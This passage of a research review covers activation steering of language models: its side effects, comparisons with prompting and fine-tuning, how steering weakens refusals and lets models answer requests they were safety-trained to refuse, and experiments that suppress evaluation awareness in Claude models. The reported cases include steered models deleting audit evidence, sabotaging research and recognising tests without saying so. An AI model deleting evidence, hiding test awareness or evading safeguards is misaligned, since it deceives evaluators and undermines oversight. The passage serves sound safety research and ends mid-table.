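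Steering can damage a model's output well before it produces gibberish. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including a few prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of success, side effects and reliability. With most adjustable methods, side effects grew along with the target behaviour, and unfamiliar prompts made this worse. On the smaller model, a mean-difference vector raised the score for its target concept by about 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in four other languages. Fluency, scored on a similar scale, fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Measuring only the target concept would have missed this extra loss of fluency.

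Researchers often check general ability with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues reduced each question to two options and reported that steering had no significant effect. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the behaviour and the sign of the vector. Guessing would score 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's lead over guessing.

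Hao and colleagues found that carelessly built vectors do far more harm. At strength 2, vectors built from a single example cut MMLU scores by 31% in Llama 3 8B and by 60% in the 70B model. With 89 examples, the 8B model's scores rose by about 4% and the 70B model's fell by about 8%. They conclude that larger models resist damage better, but although the larger model's text stayed more coherent, its MMLU scores suffered more.

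The largest losses come from *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAE features. It tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that generates contrasting examples from a description of a behaviour and picks features that distinguish them. The study tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini scored each response for the behaviour and for coherence.

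| | Llama 8B, unsteered | Llama 8B, Auto Steer | Llama 70B, unsteered | Llama 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (out of 5) | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |

An instruction in the prompt changed the behaviour less than steering did, but it did not reduce accuracy. The effects of steering varied widely around the averages. Answers to exam questions are already professional in tone, so steering for some behaviours changed little and reduced accuracy only slightly. Humour was almost absent from the unsteered answers, and steering for it reduced Llama 8B's accuracy to 32.2% and its coherence to 1.4. Steering the same model to be educational left its accuracy at 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

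Some of the lost accuracy may reflect formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues marked a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag. They also tested only one tool, at its default strength. Their results show what a user would get with the default settings, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a lower strength might have kept much of the behaviour with a far smaller loss of accuracy.

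### Effects on unrelated behaviour

Steering can change a model in unintended ways even when its MMLU score stays the same. Ong and colleagues measured these changes for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they found the range of steering strengths that left the text intact, steered at five strengths within it, and had another model score every response on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed an average of about 22 others in the smallest model and 32 or 33 in the other two. The median change across the range was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

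A single trade-off, roughly between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects. A vector for initiative, for example, is likely to make explanations longer too. But when Ong and colleagues remove this trade-off from the data, roughly half of the significant side effects stay largely the same.

Checking whether two steering vectors point the same way doesn't predict side effects well. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict the effect on refusals. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is used to steer, but their similarity is the same in both cases. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made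 it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues get better forecasts by treating the two behaviours differently. From ordinary unsteered text they learn a matrix $W$ that predicts how activations change between the layer where they add the vector and a layer four or five steps later. At the later layer they train a probe $\mathbf{r}_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The forecast for steering with $\mathbf{v}_i$ is

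$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_j$$

and its sign indicates whether behaviour $j$ will increase or decrease. Among the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. That is good enough to decide which behaviours to test first, but not to skip the tests. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second model largely agreed with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours that they covered.

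Random vectors are a useful control for the target behaviour too. Yang and colleagues used a stricter control, shuffling the labels on the contrasting examples before building the vector as usual. If the shuffled vector works nearly as well as the one built from the correct labels, the effect doesn't depend on the behaviour the examples were meant to capture.

### When the neighbouring behaviour is a safeguard

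Some side effects matter much more than others. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A vector against these refusals could easily weaken the refusals that developers want to keep. Goyal and Daumé therefore tested for three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
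- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, in this case refusing harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

They compared five methods on four models and built each vector to preserve the safeguard. For most methods, this meant adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples of good behaviour. The fifth method computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, projects the second out of the first, and then projects the resulting direction out of the model's activations.

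The table shows the model's scores on the standard tests, in percent, before and after steering with the mean-difference method. The last column shows how often the model's replies to plainly harmful requests were safe.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 |
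| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 |

Goyal and Daumé found no significant harm on these tests apart from the 8-point fall in safe replies from Llama 3.2 3B. The other methods mostly did well, but one that learns its vector by gradient training cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33% while barely reducing needless refusals. On these tests alone, a developer could reasonably have deployed several of the vectors.

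In the robustness test, however, steered models were less safe than unsteered ones when harmful requests came with text designed to get around refusals. This was true for every method and all four models. The methods that led models to answer the most harmless requests also tended to reduce robustness the most.

Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also affect the disguised ones. The two kinds of request lay close together in a plot of activations from one layer. This explanation fits the results, but a two-dimensional plot can't prove it. Of the 12 papers on steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, two had checked related behaviour and none had checked it under attack, so earlier work would have missed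 the problem. A developer could add disguised requests to the development set, though Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds of attack.

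## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Marks's rule of thumb implies that a sentence in the prompt will usually do at least as well as a steering vector when the target behaviour is visible in the output. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on behaviour of this kind. Later papers have reused the benchmark, so it also gives a rough measure of how far steering has caught up with prompting.

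### The AxBench results

AxBench covers 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from published descriptions of SAE features for two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The model has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent.

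A language model then rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0 even though their ordinary average is 1.33. An answer therefore scores 0 if it is fluent but never mentions the bridge, or if it talks about the bridge so much that it ignores the question.

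Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and five others to score it. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write a prompt for each concept, then put that prompt before the instruction.

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to the weights, while LoReFT trains a small correction to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses gradient training to learn a single vector that both detects the concept and makes the example answers more likely. The table gives average scores over two layers in each model. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

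| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and the standard difference-of-means vector scored about a quarter as much. Prompting's lead also grew with model size. On the 2B model, ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer came close to prompting, with 0.633 against 0.698. On the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other. The larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but has no obvious benefit for steering with a vector.

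The probe's scores show that a direction can detect a concept almost perfectly but barely steer the model towards it. Better detection also failed to improve steering with SAE features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor result partly reflects bad labels. Every concept came from the description of an SAE feature, which might seem to favor SAEs, but software wrote those descriptions, and many concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning. Better labels might help, but anyone who picks features by their descriptions today faces the same problem.

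AxBench suits prompting because its example answers came from prompting GPT-4o mini, so a prompt can produce every concept in it, at least in a capable model. The benchmark can show whether steering can replace a prompt, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that no prompt brings out.

### How steering caught up on AxBench

Prompting's score of 0.894 is less than half of the maximum, which left plenty of room for improvement. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate the steering vectors. This network is a copy of the Gemma model with some of the later layers removed. It takes an instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, and produces a vector for that combination. They trained it on about 16,000 such instructions.

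On concepts from its training set, HyperSteer performed about as well as prompting, scoring 0.742 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the 9B model. On new concepts it scored lower than prompting, with 0.608 against 0.762 on the 2B model and 0.934 against 1.091 on the 9B model. That is still better than ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector for every concept it is tested on. HyperSteer's scores on new concepts rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training instructions was multiplied by a given factor, so more data would probably narrow the gap further, but each equal gain would need a larger addition of data than the last.

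Heyman and Vandeputte went further with the method described in the previous section, which varies the steering strength by token and learns to reproduce the activations that an instruction causes. The table compares their results with earlier ones. Theirs are for layer 20 unless marked as all layers.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
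| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, familiar concepts | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Comparing the last four rows, which use the same training objective, shows that most of the improvement comes from steering at every layer. Varying the steering strength by token made little difference at one layer but added 0.088 and 0.067 points when the vectors acted at every layer.

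Steering vectors trained to imitate prompting can beat prompting on AxBench, where the example answers come from GPT-4o mini, a better writer than either Gemma model. The vectors learn from 72 successful answers per concept, while the prompted Gemma model gets only an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte also ran experiments in which the model wrote its own examples, and there they discarded the failures before training so that the vectors would again learn from successful answers.

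Fine-tuning is therefore the fairer comparison, since it can use the same answers. It has also improved. A newer way of training LoReFT, which Heyman and Vandeputte include for comparison, scores 0.805 on the 2B model, ahead of prompting, but only 0.757 on the 9B model. Varying-strength steering scores higher on both models. It beats prompting because it expresses the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Its lead over prompting also shrank from 0.140 on the 2B model to 0.045 on the 9B model.

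These results give little support for interpretability. HyperSteer, ReFT-r1 and Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors all come from gradient training, which doesn't use descriptions of the model's parts. SAE features, the AxBench entry that does rely on such descriptions, finished near the bottom. Shone and Dunlap's untrained neuron vectors are more encouraging, since they roughly matched trained methods.

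### A cleaner vector that needs no training

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tried to improve on the ordinary difference of means while keeping its simplicity. Their method needs no gradient training and adds one vector at one layer. It addresses a common fault in contrasting examples, where most texts that show a behaviour also share a topic and the vector therefore contains some of that topic.

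The method starts with the mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ for the target concept and subtracts $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$, the average of the means for all available concepts. It then filters the result. Let $S_c$ be a matrix that records how far the activations for concept $c$ spread from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$ in each direction. For a target $t$ and $n$ other concepts, the method computes

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{n}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c$$

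The number $r$ sets how heavily to penalise directions along which the other concepts vary. The top $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions along which the target varies a lot and the others vary little. With these as the columns of a matrix $W$, the steering vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_t = W W^{\top}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}_G)$$

To test whether the filter removes unwanted topics, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07 and scored 0.543. This is good evidence that carelessly chosen examples explain part of the poor past results of difference-of-means vectors.

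The filtered vectors beat six other steering methods on all three models and all four benchmarks that Xenos and colleagues used. On AxBench they still lost to prompting, by 0.78 to 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.84 to 1.03 on Gemma 2 9B. (These scores come from 50 concepts and a different judge, so they don't line up exactly with the earlier tables.) On the other three benchmarks the filtered vectors came out ahead. The results for Gemma 2 9B show the pattern:

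| Benchmark | No steering | Prompting | Difference of means | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from a model. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well by declining to answer. The personality test covers the Big Five traits, such as extraversion. In the emotion test, the model writes short pieces in a given mood about everyday activities.

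### Why the winner depends on the task

The two papers' AxBench results are easy to reconcile because their vectors are very different. Heyman and Vandeputte use a stronger model's answers to train vectors for every layer, while Xenos and colleagues calculate one vector for one layer. It is harder to explain why the same filtered vectors perform worse than prompting on AxBench but better elsewhere.

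Which method works better depends partly on the behaviour. An instruction-following model can mention a bridge when told to, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions work particularly well for topics. But telling a model to be truthful doesn't tell it which popular beliefs are false. A steering vector built from true and false statements may strengthen a distinction that the model already represents but doesn't always use. The TruthfulQA scores are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

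The prompt was also weak. Xenos and colleagues used one short instruction along the lines of "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B scored lower with this prompt than with none, so beating it is little evidence for steering. Xenos and colleagues also derived the vectors from labelled examples and tuned $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, using folds of the evaluation prompts. They did not tune the prompt or put any of those examples into it. When they used the same $k$ and $r$ for all concepts, prompting scored higher than steering on personality in Qwen3 8B, by 85.8 to 84.2.

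The scoring rule for personality and emotion probably also helped steering. It rates each method by the strongest expression of the trait it reaches while fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. Researchers can raise the steering strength until just before the text fails that test, but a fixed prompt gives only one result. A fairer comparison would also have varied the prompt with "somewhat", "very" and "extremely".

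Xenos and colleagues checked their automated judge against people. For ten AxBench concepts, 23 raters scored 296 answers and ranked five methods in the same order as the judge. The methods were four kinds of steering and the unsteered model, and did not include prompting. The human ratings therefore support the claim that filtering improves steering, but the comparison with prompting relies on the judge alone.

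Heyman and Vandeputte's results on other tasks were also mixed. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, and compared the trait scores with those from prompting, at the level of coherence that prompting gave. Varying-strength steering at all layers scored slightly higher than prompting on two Llama models (92.5 vs 91.5 and 96.4 vs 95.7) and much higher on Qwen 2.5 7B (83.9 vs 71.6).

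They also used IFEval, a benchmark that uses a script to check whether a model follows formatting instructions. The steered model doesn't see the instruction, so the vector has to convey it. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed.

| | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
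| Prompt plus varying strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Prompting does clearly better than steering on Gemma 2 9B and a few points better on Phi-3 mini. Steering does slightly better on Gemma 2 2B. On Mistral 7B the two perform about equally, and a constant-strength version of steering does better than both, scoring 69.2%.

Steering lost partly because five of the twelve instruction types contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "several sections" can't distinguish two from three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left those types out, steering at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models. For several instruction types, training also barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the model doesn't represent every instruction along a single direction.

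Steering can replace a prompt when the request is for more of some quality, but it does worse than a prompt when the request includes details the model must get right. Requests for a topic fall between these cases, and on AxBench the result depends on how much training went into the vector.

Adding steering to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed by 7 to 24 percentage points over the prompt alone, while coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100 (last row of the IFEval table). This is the most useful result for a practitioner, because a developer who controls the model can use both methods. Most comparisons treat them as alternatives.

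### Fine-tuning with ten examples

Fine-tuning usually improves with more data, so steering is most likely to beat it when there is very little. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* on 11 tasks, including translating quotations, solving maths problems step by step and writing code in C++ when the prompt doesn't name a language. Each task had ten example answers. The steering methods also received up to 200 prompts labelled for whether the concept was present.

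Their method, CLAS, takes a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}$ from the labelled prompts and learns from the ten answers how strongly to apply it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ at every layer. This resembles Heyman and Vandeputte's formula, except that the direction stays fixed and the strength can be negative. The table gives average accuracy over ten of the tasks.

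| Model | Fixed-strength steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

CLAS beat both fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, on the three larger models and lost to both on the smallest. Its margin over LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B was less than a point. LoRA and ReFT learned from only ten written answers, so CLAS had more supervision in total, although a yes-or-no label takes much less work to produce than a written answer.

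In the full results, CLAS loses most of its advantage when compared with a prompt that simply states the task. Averaged over the same ten tasks, the prompt scores 86.8 on Qwen and 55.9 on Llama 3.2 1B, close to CLAS on both. The CLAS average is raised by one task, refusing toxic requests. Without that task, the prompt scores higher than CLAS on both Qwen (88.9 to 85.1) and Llama 3.2 1B (56.8 to 55.2).

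A high score on that task may not be desirable. When Hsu and colleagues used CLAS to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards refusing toxic requests, it scored 100%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU questions fell by 88 points. CLAS had probably learned from ten refusals to make the model refuse nearly everything. In the same test, accuracy fell by 34 points with LoRA, 92 with ReFT and only 6 with fixed-strength steering.

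The eleventh task, which measured whether a model would answer requests that it had been safety-trained to refuse, had the opposite result. CLAS succeeded in 65 to 88% of cases and fixed-strength steering in 39 to 76%, while LoRA and ReFT succeeded in at most 2% and prompting in at most 13%. Prompting relies on the model following instructions, and safety training had taught it to refuse these ones. Steering doesn't rely on this, so it is a threat to safeguards as well as a research tool.

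Hsu and colleagues took their directions from a method that three of them had published in *Science* in February 2026, with a fourth researcher, in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. The method uses a Recursive Feature Machine, which fits a flexible curve to predict the concept's label from activations. For each of $N$ examples it computes the gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ of the prediction with respect to the activation, and then averages

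$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{g}_i\,\mathbf{g}_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $M$ is largest along the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive. The method uses $M$ to redefine which activations count as similar, refits the curve and repeats. The leading eigenvector of the final $M$ becomes the steering vector.

In the table's fixed-strength column, this method's vectors score 3 to 15 points below LoRA on all four models and 23 points below the plain prompt on Qwen. Over all 11 tasks, fixed-strength vectors from a simple difference of means did slightly better than this method's on three of the four models. The more complex method has a clearer advantage when the strength can vary. CLAS, which varies it, scored higher with this method's directions than with a difference of means on all four models, though by less than a point on two of them.

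To separate the effect of the direction from that of the learned strength, Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept direction with random directions, or with a single entry of the residual stream, and trained the strength as before. Even with the best of these substitutes, average accuracy was 10 to 17 points lower, which is how much knowing the concept's direction adds. But on Qwen, a random direction with learned strength scored 72.4, while the concept direction at a fixed strength scored 65.1. Much of the apparent control through a concept can therefore come from optimising the strength.

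A developer can use the same concept direction to change a behaviour and to monitor for it. The concept directions detected their concepts with 93 to 97% accuracy on average across layers. The directions that LoRA learned reached 70 to 74%, only a little better than random ones.

### Reasons to steer when a prompt is available

A prompt is quicker to write and needs no access to the model's activations. One advantage of steering is that its strength can be adjusted much more finely than with words like "slightly" and "very". On Qwen, Heyman and Vandeputte's steering gave a trait score of 83.9 at the coherence that prompting reached, and 96.8 when they accepted a coherence of 80 out of 100. In AxBench, however, increasing the strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction.

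Steering needs few labels, which is mainly an advantage over fine-tuning, since prompting needs none. This matters most when people can recognise a behaviour but can't describe it well, because they can sort examples into two groups and compute a vector from them. A prompt can include the same examples, but none of these papers tests such prompts thoroughly.

Steering also takes up no space in the context, the text that the model reads. Users can't see or quote a vector, and it doesn't end up far back in the text as a conversation grows. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B on five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the share fell from 91% to 71%. With the filtered vector, it fell from 93% to 80%. With ordinary difference-of-means steering,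 it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. This measure didn't cover whether replies answered the user, which strong steering tends to make less likely. Repeating the instruction every few turns would also be an obvious remedy for the prompt's decline.

Steering usually saves only a little computation compared with prompting. Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, and adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 more. A 50-token instruction adds 50 tokens to process, but a server can process them once and store the result, and each new token then needs only a little extra attention computation. The saving becomes worthwhile when a vector replaces thousands of tokens of examples in every request. HyperSteer loses much of this saving because it runs a second network to produce each vector.

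## Steering a model into situations that evaluators cannot stage

An evaluator can write a scenario in which a model finds incriminating files and has a chance to delete them. If the model thinks the scenario is a test and leaves the files alone, the evaluator still doesn't know what it would do at a real company. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on staged scenarios of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that the model recognised the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real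 extreme situations.

Newer models can be better at recognizing evaluations but less likely to mention them. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted comments about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that models that mention testing less often may not be less aware of it.

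With white-box access, researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. They look for a direction in the activations that represents "this is a test", steer against it and run the same scenario again. If the model now misbehaves, recognising the test was probably part of why it behaved well before. Strong steering can damage a model's performance whatever the vector represents, so the experiment also needs random vectors of the same length as a control, and evidence that the steered model can still do ordinary work. The black-box alternative is to write the most convincing imitation of real use possible.

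### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment of this kind with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Two pairs were about testing, including one that contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with one having a conversation with a user. Another pair contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, and the last contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one. The experimenters steered against one vector at a time at every token position, tuned the strength by hand and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts.

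The main test had 100 scenarios that tempt the model into unethical acts, such as deleting audit evidence. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested and how often it misbehaved, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Evaluation | Mentions testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective vectors | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
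| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the staged temptations, every vector reduced spoken recognition, but most raised misaligned actions only to between 1 and 5% or left them at zero. The 8–9% is the best of 14 attempts, so some of it may be luck. However, ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions on these prompts, so neither luck nor general disturbance is likely to explain the whole effect. The research sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on one or a few misaligned runs out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

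The random control also has a gap, because Anthropic matched its length to that of the SAE features, while the vectors from pairs of prompts varied in length. In one transcript, a model steered with one of those vectors worked through its overnight tasks and then deleted files that documented its own misconduct. It didn't reason about the deletion at all, which Anthropic calls unusual for unsteered misbehaviour and suggests may be because steering somewhat degraded the model's reasoning. A filter for garbled text wouldn't catch that, but testing the model on ordinary problems at the same steering strength might.

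A second worry is that the vectors may represent more than test recognition. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour usually changes dozens of others, and Anthropic considered whether its vectors also contained something about ethics. It thought this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour. But a feature's label is limited evidence of what steering with it will do. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Even if Anthropic's vectors do capture test recognition, the model need not be acting strategically. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

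An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was easier to steer into misbehaviour, and some vectors raised its misbehaviour rate on the staged temptations above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains part of the model's improvement during training and that the rest is real. That is plausible, but almost every vector also cut spoken recognition to zero in the earlier version, and the final version was less sensitive to the vectors. Some of the final model's better behaviour could therefore come from recognition that steering did not remove.

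Anthropic also steered the model during 50 automated audits, in which another model plays out a scenario over many turns. Several vectors increased behaviour that the auditor flagged, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The steered model complied with harmful instructions more often, but it didn't start pursuing its own goals. No steered version scored worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. In all these experiments, Anthropic changed the activations but not the scenarios, so the results don't show whether more realistic scenarios would have produced the same behaviour.

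Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and again ran automated audits on a steered version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding of "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model says it recognises a test much more often than earlier models did, and that the effects on behaviour were again only modest.

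### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluators can discard transcripts in which a model mentions that it is being tested, so suppressing test awareness is most useful if models recognise tests without saying so. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.6 does this, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They covered 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's response and generated a description of the activations at each one. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grader model found a reference to being evaluated in any of the 50 descriptions.

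By this measure, recognition exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing. Voiced recognition exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer. In that scenario, the descriptions showed less recognition than the model voiced, apparently because 50 tokens out of several thousand usually don't include the short passage where the model voices it.

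The 5% line comes from a control. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged 2, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true background rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Each transcript also gets 50 chances to be counted. If the method wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware:

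$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

Evaluations just above the threshold are therefore weak cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. Their steering results are firmer evidence that the measure tracks something real. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the model never mentioned testing.

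Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a behavioural alternative to steering, in which Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just measured it in the lab. Measured recognition of the tests stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. Claude didn't rewrite the system prompts, because they describe tools that some tasks need, so signs of a test may have remained there. Rewriting and steering both reduced recognition, but the researchers didn't test which changes the model's behaviour more.

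### A vector against a sentence in the prompt

Donnelly and colleagues compare prompting and steering directly. They trained a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that does this, then trained it on edited answers to stop it from discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt, so they can measure both methods on the same scale.

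Donnelly and colleagues computed the steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair stating that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They used the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the sign's meaning, and tuned the vector's strength on separate prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign. Every condition used a system prompt identifying the model as a member of the fictional family.

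| Test set | Nothing added | "Not an evaluation" in prompt | "Deployment" in prompt | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
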